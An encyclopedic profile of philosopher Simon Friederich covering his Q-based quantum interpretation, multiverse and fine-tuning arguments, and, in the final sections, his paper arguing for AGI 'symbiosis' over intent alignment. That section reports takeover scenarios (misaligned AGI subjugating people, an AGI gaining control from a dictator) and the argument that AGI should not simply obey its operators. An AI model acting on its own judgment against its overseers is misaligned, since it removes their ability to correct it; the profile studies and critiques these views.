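# Simon Friederich: from philosophy of physics to writing on AI

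## Who is Simon Friederich, and how did their work on quantum theory develop?

Simon Friederich is a philosopher of science at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands who works mainly on the philosophy of physics, the study of what physical theories mean and how far evidence can support them. Since 2023 Friederich has also published on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across almost all cognitive tasks. They made the unusual proposal that liberal democracies should aim for symbiosis with AGI rather than alignment, which is loosely the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want. They also teach a course on existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

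### From Göttingen to Groningen

Friederich studied physics and philosophy in Göttingen and Lausanne and then took two doctorates, one in theoretical physics at Heidelberg and one in philosophy at Bonn, according to University College Groningen's *Dr. Simon Friederich*. Christof Wetterich supervised the physics doctorate, which was on the Hubbard model, a simplified model of electrons in a crystal. In the model, electrons hop between neighbouring sites of a lattice, and putting two electrons on the same site takes extra energy. Physicists use it to study why some materials carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures. In *Research interests*, Friederich mentions three co-authored papers on how this superconductivity relates to antiferromagnetism, a state in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. The papers used a renormalization group method, which accounts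 for fluctuations in a system scale by scale. Wetterich had made important contributions to this method.

Friederich then held a postdoc in Wuppertal, in the research collaboration "Epistemology of the LHC" (the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva). They next spent time in Cambridge as an academic visitor, and from 2012 to 2014 stood in as professor of theoretical philosophy at Göttingen. Friederich is an external member of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, and their profile there, *Friederich, Simon*, lists their next position as assistant professor in Groningen, at both the Faculty of Philosophy and University College Groningen. They held the college post by September 2017, the date of the ceremony announced in University College Groningen's *Simon Friederich appointed as new member at Young Academy Groningen*.

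Friederich is now an associate professor at the University of Groningen. The university's staff page, *S.M. (Simon) Friederich, Dr*, also lists an associate editorship at *Foundations of Physics* and work for the *Journal for General Philosophy of Science*. The Dutch research council NWO funded Friederich's project on multiverse theories from 2016 to 2019 with a Veni grant, and it funds the current quantum work, "Saving Reality with Exotic Causality", with a Vidi grant.

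### A therapy for the measurement problem

Quantum theory describes a system by a quantum state, which can combine several possibilities in a superposition. The measurement problem arises when somebody measures such a system, as French (2026) notes in *Emily Adlam's Saving Science from Quantum Mechanics*. Suppose an electron's spin is in a superposition of up and down. If the detector measuring it obeys the same equation as the electron, the detector should end up in a superposition of reading "up" and reading "down", but nobody has ever seen a detector do that. Textbooks add a rule that the state "collapses" to one result upon measurement, without defining precisely what counts as a measurement.

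Friederich's first answer was to deny that the state describes the electron at all. Friederich (2013), in *Quantum Theory as a Method*, called this view the Rule Perspective and the approach "therapeutic", because it aimed to dissolve the paradoxes by clarifying what quantum states are, without new physics. *Interpreting Quantum Theory* (Friederich, 2014) is the book-length version. On this account, a quantum state reflects the epistemic relation between a system and the agent who assigns the state. Two agents with different information may therefore assign different states to one electron without either making a mistake. Collapse is the agent's adjustment of the state after learning a result, rather than a physical event. Similarly, when two entangled particles are far apart, measuring one changes the state an agent assigns to the other, but nothing has to travel between them.

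The approach belongs to a family of views that goes back to the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys them in *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory*. Any such view has to explain how an agent can assign the wrong state if there is no true state. Friederich's answer, as the "Rule" in the label suggests, is that an assignment is correct when it follows the rules for assigning states, given what the agent knows. At about the same time, Friederich took a similar approach in the philosophy of mathematics, taking up Wittgenstein's idea that mathematical sentences work as norms more than as descriptions.

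Florian Boge reviewed Friederich's *Interpreting Quantum Theory* favorably in *Erkenntnis* in 2017, writing that it "sheds new light on the status of the quantum state". The standing objection to interpretations like Friederich's, which treat the quantum state as reflecting an agent's knowledge, is that they leave unspecified the reality which that knowledge is about.

Friederich too grew "increasingly dissatisfied" with the earlier work, as they write on the Groningen page, and started a new programme for that reason. They don't explain the dissatisfaction there, but the later papers strongly suggest a reason. Friederich (2025), in *Sharp values for all dynamical variables via Anti-Wick Quantization*, calls it "profoundly unsatisfying" to treat statements about unmeasured quantities as meaningless, which is the textbook attitude. The therapeutic approach only reinterprets the quantum state,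 so it does little to address this objection.

### Sharp values

In the new programme, as in the old one, the quantum state expresses incomplete knowledge, but now that knowledge is about a definite fact.

The model is classical statistical mechanics, in which every molecule in a gas has an exact position and momentum. Physicists don't know these values, so they use a probability distribution over phase space, the space of all possible positions and momenta. They predict a quantity by averaging it over that distribution. Classical statistical mechanics has no measurement problem, because every quantity has a sharp value whether or not anyone measures it. Einstein expected quantum theory to eventually take this form.

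Friederich came to the idea through retrocausality, the hypothesis that later events can influence earlier ones. They wrote an encyclopedia article on it with Pete Evans. The physicist Ken Wharton then pointed Friederich to work by Peter Drummond. Drummond and Margaret Reid had proposed in 2020 that a well-known function on phase space, the Q-function, is an actual probability distribution. Fritz Bopp had suggested much the same in 1956. In *Introducing the Q-based interpretation of quantum theory*, Friederich (2021) named the idea and gave it its first full philosophical defence.

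Physicists already had several functions that re-express a quantum state on phase space. The best known, the Wigner function, dips below zero in small regions, and negative probabilities make no sense. Blurring it slightly, on the scale of Planck's constant ħ, removes the negative patches, and what comes out is the Husimi Q-function:

Q(α) = ⟨α|ρ|α⟩ / π

Here α is a complex number that encodes a position and a momentum, ρ is the quantum state, and |α⟩ is a coherent state, a wave packet concentrated as tightly around that position and momentum as the uncertainty principle allows. Q is never negative and integrates to 1.

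Quantum theory represents each classical quantity by an operator, and a recipe for going from one to the other is called quantization. There are several recipes because the order of operators matters. For a harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring, the basic operators are a, which takes the oscillator down one energy level, and a†, which takes it up one. The classical quantity |α|² could become a†a, aa†, or the average of the two. Friederich chooses anti-Wick quantization, which always puts a to the left of a†. It is the only standard recipe for which the quantum expectation value of a quantity is exactly its ordinary average over Q.

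One can check this by hand for the oscillator in its lowest energy state, where Q = exp(−|α|²)/π. A thin ring of radius r = |α| in phase space has area 2πr dr, so the average of |α|² is the integral of 2r³ exp(−r²) from zero to infinity, which is 1. The operator a† lifts the lowest state by one level and a brings it back, so the expectation value of aa† is also 1. The order a†a would give 0, since there is no level below the lowest. The symmetric average of the two orders, which the more popular Weyl quantization prescribes, gives ½.

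Q also can't be concentrated arbitrarily tightly around a point. Friederich interprets this as the uncertainty principle, now understood as a limit on what anyone can know about the system's location in phase space, even though that location is always exact.

### Does it fit the experiments?

The ½ in that example is a sign that Q may not be a probability distribution. Most physicists would say it is not a true one, and *Theory of Quantum Phase Space* (2026) gives the standard reason. Adding up Q over all momenta should give the probability of finding the particle at each position, which is |ψ(x)|² in ordinary quantum mechanics, but it gives a smeared version of |ψ(x)|² instead.

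Friederich takes the worry seriously and doubts that everyone will be convinced by the reply that the interpretation merely relabels which operator goes with which quantity. In Friederich's comparison, a theory that predicts all of a traffic monitor's readings correctly but describes them as "speed minus 10 km/h" is wrong if the monitor really measures speed.

The better reply draws on John Bell, who insisted that we directly observe only things like the positions of instrument pointers. Friederich therefore models a measurement with a macroscopic pointer, where each possible result corresponds to its own large region of the pointer's phase space. The system starts in a superposition with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, and decoherence (the effect of the surroundings on a large object) suppresses the interference between the alternatives. The pointer's Q-function then becomes a sum of separate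 humps, and the hump for result j has weight |cⱼ|², the textbook probability. The smearing is on the scale of ħ, which is far too fine to matter for a pointer. When the physicist finds the pointer in region j, ordinary Bayesian updating on Q reproduces the collapse rule.

This is a decent argument for consistency. It is a weaker argument that the sharp values contribute anything, because it takes the final state from ordinary quantum mechanics and only then derives Q from it. The first open question Friederich listed in 2021 was whether the interpretation is empirically adequate.

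A stranger drawback is that a system's exact location does not carry all the information that links its preparation to a later measurement result. The Q-functions of two states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty usually overlap. A system might therefore sit at a point where either preparation could have put it, even though the result is certain and depends on which preparation took place. Friederich thus gives up λ-mediation, the assumption that the exact location does carry all this information. Matthew Leifer and Matthew Pusey regard λ-mediation as a core feature of realism, since the real state of a system is supposed to explain what experiments show. Friederich follows Emily Adlam's argument that physicists who already accept non-locality in space have no good reason to insist on locality in time. That may be right, but it makes the comparison with a classical gas much weaker,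 because once you know where every molecule in such a gas is and how it is moving, knowing its history adds nothing.

### Two theorems against sharp values

Two famous results seem to rule out the project. Friederich responds to them in two papers in *Physics Letters A* and *Annals of Physics*. The MaRDI portal's publication page, *Simon Friederich*, lists both papers under February 2026.

The Kochen-Specker theorem shows that values cannot be assigned to all of a system's operators at once if its state space has three or more dimensions and the values must obey the same algebra as the operators whenever the operators commute. For example, if A and B commute and C = AB, the value of C must be the value of A times the value of B. The proof uses projection operators, which equal their own squares. By the product rule, their values must equal their own squares too, so each is 0 or 1, but no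 assignment of zeros and ones is consistent for all of them.

Friederich and Tyagi (2024), in *Kochen-Specker non-contextuality through the lens of quantization*, argue against the product rule. In their view, the actual physical quantities are functions on phase space, and operators only represent them in calculations. Quantization preserves sums but does not generally preserve products, so there is no reason to expect the values to multiply like the operators. Under anti-Wick quantization, for example, the square of the position operator represents x² − l²/2 rather than x², where l is a length scale of the oscillator. Weyl quantization also fails to preserve products that mix position and momentum.

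The argument works, although it has the odd result that the value associated with the squared position operator is negative near x = 0. Friederich and Tyagi can accept this because, on their view, that operator isn't the square of the position. Anyone who thinks of operators as the real quantities will find it harder to accept. The argument also doesn't address other notions of contextuality, notably Robert Spekkens's, which presuppose λ-mediation and which Friederich rejects for that reason.

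Bell's theorem shows that no theory satisfying two conditions can produce all the correlations between distant measurements that quantum theory predicts and experiments confirm. The first condition, statistical independence, is that the earlier state of the particles doesn't correlate with the later choice of what to measure. The second, local causality, is that a measurement result doesn't correlate with a distant result or a distant choice, given everything in their common past. In the *Physics Letters A* paper, Friederich gives up local causality. The phase-space variables obey probabilistic laws that run backward in time as well as forward, and the backward laws violate local causality. The paper only sketches this and refers to worked examples elsewhere for systems of two or three modes.

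Drummond and Reid, the physicists who inspired the programme, say this amounts to retrocausality, but in 2021 Friederich found no compelling argument that it does. On the usual account of causation, an experimenter influences the past only if changing a setting now would change the earlier state, and backward-running probabilities don't by themselves make that possible. The March 2026 version keeps statistical independence, so by this test it contains no retrocausality either, although the grant title suggests otherwise.

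### The missing law of motion

Sharp values at every instant are not enough. One also wants to know how they change, and here the programme is furthest from finished. The fullest attempt so far is the two-part work by Friederich and Tyagi (2026), *Can Quantum Field Theory be Recovered from Time-Symmetric Stochastic Mechanics?*

Part I starts from the classical equation for how a probability distribution moves through phase space and adds randomness. Ordinary randomness makes distributions spread out towards the future and so picks out a direction of time, whereas quantum evolution has no preferred direction. Friederich and Tyagi therefore require that the random part vanish as ħ goes to zero, that the equation work the same in both time directions, that energy stay constant on average, and that the equation take the simplest available form. In the resulting equation, spreading along some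 directions exactly balances narrowing along others. For a certain class of quantum field theories, it is identical to the Schrödinger equation written in terms of Q.

The match is striking, though a little less so on inspection. The conditions leave one constant free, which is set by comparison with quantum theory, and the demand for simplicity is defended partly on the ground that a more complicated choice would have spoiled the match. The class is also narrow. It includes fields without interactions and the Bose-Hubbard model, which describes ultracold atoms in a lattice of light and is related to the model from Friederich's time in Heidelberg. It excludes the self-interactions of the Higgs field and of gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force.

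In Part II, Friederich and Tyagi ask whether actual trajectories underlie the equation. Drummond had shown how to construct such trajectories by fixing half of the coordinates at the start and the other half at the end. Every path in between then has a genuine, positive probability, and averaging over different choices of the fixed values gives a distribution that obeys the equation. Friederich and Tyagi used Anthropic's Claude models to get feedback on Part II and help work out its arguments.

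Every Q-function also obeys the equation, but it doesn't follow that every Q-function is one of these averages. Friederich and Tyagi call this the "representability gap". One can try to avoid the gap by keeping only the trajectories that match a given Q-function at the start. These trajectories are valid, but their distribution will in general drift away from what the Schrödinger equation predicts. In 2021 Friederich had presented Drummond's construction as a positive answer to the question of an underlying dynamics. By 2026, Friederich and Tyagi saw "no robust reason to expect" the gap to close in general. The gap may not arise in parametric amplification, where the two sets of coordinates evolve independently. Drummond and Reid use this process as their model of a measurement.

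## What has Friederich argued about fine-tuning and the multiverse?

Between the therapeutic book of 2014 and the Q-based interpretation of 2021, Friederich worked on whether there are other universes with different physics, and how anyone could find out. A journalist friend's radio feature first drew their attention to the subject in 2008. They taught courses on it at Göttingen, and the Veni grant then paid for a project called "Epistemology of the Multiverse". The main result was the book *Multiverse Theories* (Friederich, 2021). Friederich had submitted an earlier version in Munich as the thesis for their habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship.

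In the preface, Friederich writes that the question of whether other universes exist "leaves me rather cold", as does the question of whether anyone can test for them. They hoped this indifference would make the book fairer, but admit that it sometimes made the work hard to care about.

### Fine-tuning for life

Physicists can measure some constants, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of forces, but can't derive them. The universe is fine-tuned for life if slight differences in some of these constants, or in the conditions of the early universe, would have made life impossible. (This is unrelated to the fine-tuning of AI models.) Friederich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Fine-Tuning*, revised in February 2026, collects the examples.

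One example is the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. If it were more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all the hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe. If it were weaker by a similar amount, stars would have made few or no elements beyond hydrogen. The range in which stars make large amounts of both carbon and oxygen is much narrower.

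The cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, is a more extreme case. Theory leads physicists to expect a value between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹²³ times larger than the observed one, depending on the assumptions. Galaxies can form only if the value is at most a few powers of ten above the observed one.

Lewis, Barnes and Goff (2025), in *Cosmological fine-tuning*, consider it clear by now that our universe is sensitive to small changes in its physics. The astrophysicist Fred Adams is more cautious, and thinks that the habitable range is considerable and that a universe with slightly weaker gravity and a slightly stronger strong force, among other changes, might have given life more opportunities than ours does. Friederich doesn't try to settle this and assumes in the multiverse work that at least some constants are fine-tuned.

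Even so, the constants may not need explaining. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, and nobody looks for a reason why that sequence came up. Some philosophers likewise attribute the constants to chance. Cory Juhl adds that living things depend on many independent facts, so we should expect them to be sensitive to the constants. Others hope, as Einstein did, that a future theory will fix the constants uniquely. But string theory, a leading candidate for a unified theory, seems to allow something like 10⁵⁰⁰ lowest-energy states, each with its own effective laws and constants.

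Another response is that a designer chose the constants. In the book's *Introduction*, Friederich argues that this response faces a dilemma. If the designer resembles the gods of traditional religions, we can guess what they would want, but Friederich thinks this hypothesis lost its scientific credibility after Darwin. If the designer is something much more abstract, we have no idea whether it would favour life. These problems leave the multiverse as the remaining response.

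### The standard argument and the inverse gambler's fallacy

The multiverse that physicists discuss most, the landscape multiverse, combines string theory with eternal inflation. In inflationary cosmology, the very early universe expanded extremely fast. In many models this expansion never stops everywhere at once and keeps producing separate "island universes". If different islands settle into different string-theory states, every possible set of constants turns up somewhere.

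The standard argument for a multiverse uses Bayes' theorem. Let M be the hypothesis that there are many varied universes, U the hypothesis that there is just one, and R the fact that at least one universe has the right constants for life. Then

P(M | R) / P(U | R) = [P(R | M) / P(R | U)] × [P(M) / P(U)]

The last ratio compares how plausible the hypotheses were to begin with. If there are enough universes, R is practically certain, so P(R | M) is close to 1. If there is only one universe and life needs fine-tuning, P(R | U) is very small. Suppose someone initially thinks a single universe is ten times as likely as a multiverse, and gives a single universe a one-in-a-thousand chance of having the right constants. After taking R into account, they should favour the multiverse by 100 to 1.

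Oddly, the starting probabilities have to belong to somebody who doesn't yet know that a life-friendly universe exists, and so doesn't know that they are alive themselves. Juhl suspects that nobody can justify a decent starting probability for M from that position without secretly using the fact that life exists, which would count the same evidence twice. Friederich thinks that one can avoid the double counting with some care.

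The more famous objection comes from Ian Hacking, who described the inverse gambler's fallacy in 1987. Philip Goff gives the classic example in *Why the Multiverse Can't Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022), on the blog Conscience and Consciousness. You walk into a casino, see someone roll a double six, and infer that lots of people must be playing. The chance of at least one double six in 100 rolls is 1 − (35/36)¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. But the chance that the roll in front of you is a double six is 1/36 however many other people are rolling dice, so seeing one is no evidence about how many others are playing.

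Hacking applied the charge only to universes that follow one another in time, but Roger White extended it in 2000 to multiverses in general. According to White, the standard argument uses the wrong evidence. We know that *this* universe is life-friendly, which is more specific than R, and the existence of other universes does not make this one more likely to be life-friendly.

Defenders of the standard argument reply that a visitor to a casino can see any roll, but nobody can find themselves in a universe without life. P. J. McGrath therefore changed the example so that you wait outside and the staff call you in only when somebody rolls a double six. The chance that they call you is 1/36 if there is one roll and 94% if there are 100, so being called in favours 100 rolls over one by a factor of about 34.

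White answered that we were never "disembodied spirits waiting for a big bang" to give us a home. Peter Epstein replied that we weren't spirits watching this particular universe and hoping it would support life, either. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

 Each side has a picture of how we came to be here, and nothing in ordinary reasoning about dice says which picture to use.

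To find better comparisons, Friederich (2018) examines two other fine-tuning problems in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*. In both, the parallel inference looks acceptable at first sight. The book adds more cases, including a fine-tuned planet. If people learned how special a planet must be to support life and had never seen another one, it would seem sensible for them to suspect that there are many others, most of them barren. But Friederich finds every such comparison either too unlike the universe or ambiguous in the same way, and suspects that the accepted standards of rationality don't determine whether the standard argument is fallacious.

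That verdict is hard to refute, but there is a serious alternative. In 2022, Yoaav Isaacs, John Hawthorne and Jeffrey Sanford Russell proved that a wide class of rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world gives the multiverse at least some support, a result Friederich reports in his own encyclopedia article. If most of the worked-out rules agree, the question may be less open than he suggests, although the support could be very small.

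### A new argument

Because the old dispute seemed deadlocked, Friederich (2019) tried to avoid it in *A New Fine-Tuning Argument for the Multiverse*, using an argument modeled on an episode from cosmology. In the 1930s Paul Dirac noticed that electromagnetism is about 10⁴⁰ times as strong as gravity between an electron and a proton, and that the age of the universe in atomic units is about the same number. Dirac guessed that the match holds at all times, which would require gravity to weaken as the universe ages. In 1961 Robert Dicke showed that the match could be explained without weakening gravity. Creatures like us depend on stars like the Sun and on elements from supernovae, so we could only have found ourselves in the period when the two numbers roughly match.

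Friederich's new argument follows Dicke, who took our existence for granted and asked what we should then expect to observe. The standard multiverse argument instead starts from the claim that our existence is surprising.

It compares two theories that both fit our measurements of some constant λ. The single-universe theory says λ has the observed value everywhere, while the multiverse theory says it varies across universes. The single-universe theory normally has a big advantage, because it predicts the observed value. If λ could take 1,000 values, all equally common across the multiverse, the multiverse theory would give the observed value a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the single-universe theory would give it a probability of 1.

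Now suppose physicists find that only two of the 1,000 values allow life. Everyone in the multiverse who measures λ must get one of those two, so the probability of the observed value rises to about 1 in 2. The multiverse theory's disadvantage shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 2. The argument assumes from the start that our universe is life-friendly, so it doesn't require other universes to make that more likely. It also doesn't need the strange person who is unaware of their own existence.

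How much this helps the multiverse theory depends on how plausible it was already. If it was ten times as plausible as its rival before anyone measured λ, perhaps because it is more elegant, the odds go from 100 to 1 against it to 5 to 1 in its favour. If it was ten times less plausible, the odds are still 20 to 1 against it. Friederich therefore concludes only that fine-tuning may make it rational to believe in a multiverse somewhat more strongly than before. Strong belief would require a specific multiverse theory that is attractive for other reasons.

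The argument also needs the premise that learning that life requires fine-tuning does not otherwise change the relative plausibility of the two theories. Friederich defends this premise by arguing that the physical and chemical conditions for life have nothing to do with a theory's elegance or simplicity. Published criticism has targeted this premise rather than the argument's escape from the fallacy. With the numbers above, on White's view, the multiverse theory gives this particular universe only a 2-in-1,000 chance of being life-friendly, whereas the single-universe theory makes it certain. Discovering this should cut the plausibility of the multiverse theory by a factor of 500, which exactly cancels the gain from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. So the new argument avoids the fallacy as its critics stated it, but anyone who agrees with White has good reason to reject the premise.

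### Can anyone test a multiverse theory?

Physicists can't visit other universes, so they have to test a multiverse theory by what it implies about ours. This is difficult when the theory implies that nearly everything happens somewhere. The usual approach is to treat the theory as predicting what a typical observer in the multiverse would see. The underlying rule, which Nick Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random pick from some class of observers. It applies to self-locating beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* defines as beliefs about one's own position in the world, rather than about how the world is in itself.

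Mark Srednicki and James Hartle proposed treating the choice of which observers belong in the reference class as one more empirical hypothesis, to be tested along with the theory. In *Testing Multiverse Theories* (Friederich, 2021), Friederich calls this incoherent and offers the "background information constraint" instead. Under this constraint, you count exactly those observers you could be, given the background information you are using, provided that this information doesn't favour any of them over the others. For example, if you take it as known that you live near a star, you leave out observers who don't live near one. The idea builds on *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (Friederich, 2017).

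The constraint also helps with some well-known puzzles, which Friederich discusses in *Puzzles of Self-Locating Belief* (2021). In the Doomsday Argument, you treat yourself as a random pick from all humans who will ever live. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far. Your place in the order of births has a probability of 1 in 200 billion if the final total is 200 billion, and is a thousand times less probable if the total is 200 trillion. According to the argument, you should therefore believe much more strongly in early extinction, even though you haven't examined any actual dangers. On Friederich's approach, the mistake is in the choice of class, the group you treat yourself as picked from. People who estimate humanity's prospects already know roughly when they live, so given what they know, they could not be someone born in the distant future. Future people therefore don't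 belong in the class, and without them the shift in belief disappears.

This solution gives cosmologists a principled answer about whom to count, but the counting itself is difficult, as Friederich explains in the chapter on applying the constraint in practice. Nobody can calculate the number of observers in a region of space, so cosmologists use a stand-in, such as the share of ordinary matter in large galaxies or the amount of entropy produced. Different stand-ins can give different predictions.

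The problem is worse in an endlessly inflating multiverse, because it contains infinitely many observers of nearly every kind, and fractions of an infinite collection depend on the order in which you count its members. Half of the whole numbers are even if you list them in the usual order, but only a third are if you list two odd numbers for every even one, and you never run out of either. Cosmologists need a rule for taking such fractions, known as a measure, and they have no agreed way to choose one. Max Tegmark has called this measure problem the greatest crisis in physics today.

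Friederich's main objection concerns the researchers as much as the mathematics. Social scientists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for analyses that involve many defensible choices, where people favour, often unintentionally, the choices that give the result they want. Cosmologists who derive a prediction from a multiverse theory choose the stand-in and the measure, and they usually know the measured value before they start. Friederich therefore regards any claimed success as untrustworthy. Friederich also discusses whether the remedies of the open-science movement could help. Fixing the method in advance would do some good, but researchers would still choose it knowing the published value of the constant.

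The multiverse theories with the best chance of passing a test are those in which all the universes are alike in many respects. They make firm predictions because it hardly matters which universe you are in. But they are the least useful for explaining fine-tuning, because a multiverse can explain it only if the constants vary between universes.

Friederich is harsher on more extravagant multiverses. David Lewis held that all possible worlds are real, and Tegmark holds that all mathematical structures are physically real. Friederich argues that nobody can coherently believe either view in full seriousness. He objects that countless people in Lewis's worlds find that the future stops resembling the past, and that Lewis gives no good reason to be confident that we aren't among them.

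In *Are We Living in a Multiverse?* (Friederich, 2020), a short summary for general readers, Friederich agrees with the cosmologist Martin Rees that a multiverse is a serious scientific possibility, and with the physicist Paul Steinhardt that we may never be able to test a specific version rigorously. He adds that even the most advanced scientists of the future may never find out whether we live in one.

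### How readers received the book

The publisher's page for Friederich's book carries only praise, as such pages usually do, but the praise comes from people who disagree about string theory. Peter Woit, a prominent critic of the theory, and Richard Dawid, who has defended it on the ground that it has few serious rivals, both call the book even-handed. Dawid isn't a neutral judge, because he worked with Friederich on a critique of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory. Rodney Holder, in *Science and Christian Belief*, also found the treatment very fair. Peter Bussey recommended the book in *Contemporary Physics* but warned that physicists may find the philosophical approach "demanding at times".

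The main disagreement is over how bleak the prospects for testing are. *Holistic Versus Fragmented Multiverses* (2025) calls Friederich's assessment nuanced but his stance pessimistic, citing the book's verdict that predictions would be "hopelessly unreliable". The philosopher Chris Smeenk shares Friederich's scepticism about the measure problem, while Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius are more hopeful of a solution. If Dorr and Arntzenius are right, cosmologists would no longer face one of the choices that worry Friederich, but they would still have to decide what to count as an observer.

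## How did Friederich come to write on AI, and why symbiosis instead of alignment?

By early 2020, Friederich had taught a university course on existential risks using a 2008 essay collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Friederich then switched the course to a new textbook, *The Precipice*, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how large these risks are. Friederich's *Example syllabus "Existential Risks"* describes this version, which they taught to liberal arts students in Groningen and master's students at LMU Munich.

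One of the sixteen classes was on AI. Friederich used it to clear up misunderstandings, for instance that the worry is about killer robots or machines suddenly becoming sentient. The class before it was on dystopias, and students had to consider whether an attempt to prevent an existential catastrophe might lock in a dystopian future. Friederich's first AI paper is largely about a version of that question. The syllabus also includes a test in which students state how likely various claims are to be true, and lose marks for misplaced confidence. When Friederich tried it in Munich, about half the class scored lower than they would have by answering "50%" every time.

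Friederich reviewed Toby Ord's *The Precipice* with Emilie Aebischer, and wrote about global catastrophes with the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry. In *Why you should read Toby Ord's new book on existential catastrophes*, Boudry (2020) suspected that Ord's estimates were too high, including a 1-in-30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a century. But he also quoted a forthcoming piece he wrote with Friederich, in which they argued that protection is prudent even if the chances are small, because the stakes and the uncertainty are so great.

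The two also worked on energy. In *Ethics of Nuclear Energy in Times of Climate Change*, Friederich and Boudry (2022) favour large investments in nuclear power, because relying only on renewables could become very expensive as emissions approach zero. In an op-ed, they add that democracies should not leave such an important technology to Russia and China. Friederich sympathises with ecomodernism, the environmentalist movement that puts its hopes in advanced technology, and chaired the German-speaking branch of RePlanet, a campaign network with similar views.

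Later in 2022, Friederich and Jonathan Symons of Macquarie University published *Operationalising sustainability*, a paper on investment rules that favour "sustainable" activities. Friederich and Symons (2022) argue that regulators face a dilemma, because the things they can measure, such as a stock of some form of capital, need not track the welfare of future people, and anything that does is too hard to measure. *The future of intelligence in the Universe* (Friederich and Wenmackers, 2023) applies lessons from the fine-tuning debate to the far future. It responds to Robin Hanson and colleagues, who had argued that fast-expanding civilisations will soon, by cosmic standards, dominate the universe, since this would explain why we find ourselves so early in its history. The paper argues that this inference fails for much the same reasons as the Doomsday Argument.

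A search found no full first-person account of why Friederich turned to AI. On their University of Groningen page, they write that they are very concerned about the transition to a world with advanced AI, but they don't explain how the concern arose. The closest they come is in their first AI paper, where they thank Michelle Hutchinson, of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, for encouraging them to go into the topic. In an undated statement for RePlanet, Friederich mentions AI only as one of the technologies that could give people better lives, and the catastrophic risks they list are pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

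### The danger of an obedient machine

Friederich's first AI paper, *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, came out in the journal *AI and Ethics* in March 2023. Friederich (2023) agrees with many AI safety researchers that catastrophically misaligned AGI, which would subjugate or kill people because its goals conflict with human welfare, may be one of the largest risks of the coming decades. Friederich also makes the unusual claim that successful alignment would be catastrophic.

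Friederich uses "alignment" in the narrow sense that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls intent alignment, in which an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want it to do. The system's objective must reward the behaviour the operators intend (outer alignment), and what the system learns in training must carry over to the situations where people use it (inner alignment). An intent-aligned system can still fail through incompetence or misunderstanding, so Christiano treats intent alignment as a minimum rather than a guarantee.

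Friederich doubts that alignment is even a minimum requirement for a good transition to AGI. They call the transition good, from the standpoint of liberal democracies, if the resulting systems help meet basic needs, improve human welfare, respect human and civil rights and fit in with democratic institutions. These conditions don't require the systems to do what their operators want.

Obedience makes things worse, because an intent-aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. It is also far more capable than any human and could, for example, make scientific and technological breakthroughs by itself. Whoever controls it may therefore have more power than any existing technology, including nuclear weapons, can give them, especially if they have a near-monopoly.

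Friederich describes several ways this could end badly, the most obvious of which is military. AGI could be a more versatile weapon than any we have. Its operators could use it more selectively than nuclear bombs, or use it to manipulate or displace the people who control those bombs.

Another is a dictatorship that never ends. Dictators have to worry about rivals at home, enemies abroad and fights over the succession. AGI could help them against rivals through surveillance and against enemies through military superiority. Friederich adds, while admitting that this is speculative, that life-extension research could delay the succession.

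A dictator might also keep giving the AGI more autonomy because it deals with threats better than they can, and eventually be unable to take back control. The AGI would then be in charge, even though it started out perfectly obedient.

Friederich regards each of these scenarios as extremely speculative but claims that *some* such disaster is probable, perhaps inevitable, given enough time. The first operators might be benevolent and use AGI to fight poverty and climate change, but power can corrupt them, and sooner or later other people will take over.

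Friederich borrows Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which come from moving between two states of affairs, and state risks, which last as long as the state does. Misalignment is mostly a transition risk, because it nearly disappears once people know how to build intent-aligned AGI and do so. The abuse of aligned AGI is a state risk, because it remains as long as the AGI exists.

Friederich gives no figures, but if the chance of catastrophic abuse were 1% per year, the chance of getting through a century without it would be about 37%, and the chance of getting through five centuries would be below 1%. Disaster is nearly certain only if the yearly risk stays high. If it started at 1% and halved every decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would be about 82%. To argue that disaster is nearly certain, Friederich therefore has to show that the obvious ways institutions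 could reduce the risk would fail.

### Balance, ban or regulate?

Friederich doubts that a "multipolar" world, in which several operators of aligned AGI keep each other in check, would be stable. Nuclear deterrence is already fragile, and it works partly because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for something else. Hostile use of AGI could be covert, gradual and deniable, so it would be hard to agree on what counts as an attack. Even a stable balance between states would leave each state's citizens facing a government or company with enormous power over them.

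A ban is the most drastic option, and Friederich concedes that one may see it as the genuinely precautionary one. But regulators would struggle to separate AGI research from the rest of AI, enforcement would be intrusive, and developers in other countries would carry on. Democracies that banned AGI might then lose their influence over how others build it. This last objection is a good one against a ban by democracies alone, but much weaker against an international agreement. Friederich says only that a ban could make the risks worse.

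The most conventional remedy is to allow AGI but restrict who can use it and for what, as democracies do with weapons and secret information. Elected leaders might have access to its most powerful functions under strict rules. But if a leader decides to break the rules, an AGI aligned with that leader will help. Friederich compares such an AGI to a police force or army that puts the leader's wishes above the law.

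The argument about dictatorship is the most convincing part of the case. Would-be dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. An obedient AGI would remove that obstacle.

But the comparison only shows that AGI should refuse *some* orders. We want soldiers to refuse illegal commands and obey legal ones, and we don't usually conclude that an army should have no commander. An AGI could likewise follow its operators' instructions within the law. Friederich cites one such proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "law-following AI", in a footnote as similar in spirit. He should have discussed it at more length, since it might remove much of the danger without giving up human command.

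### AGI as an institution

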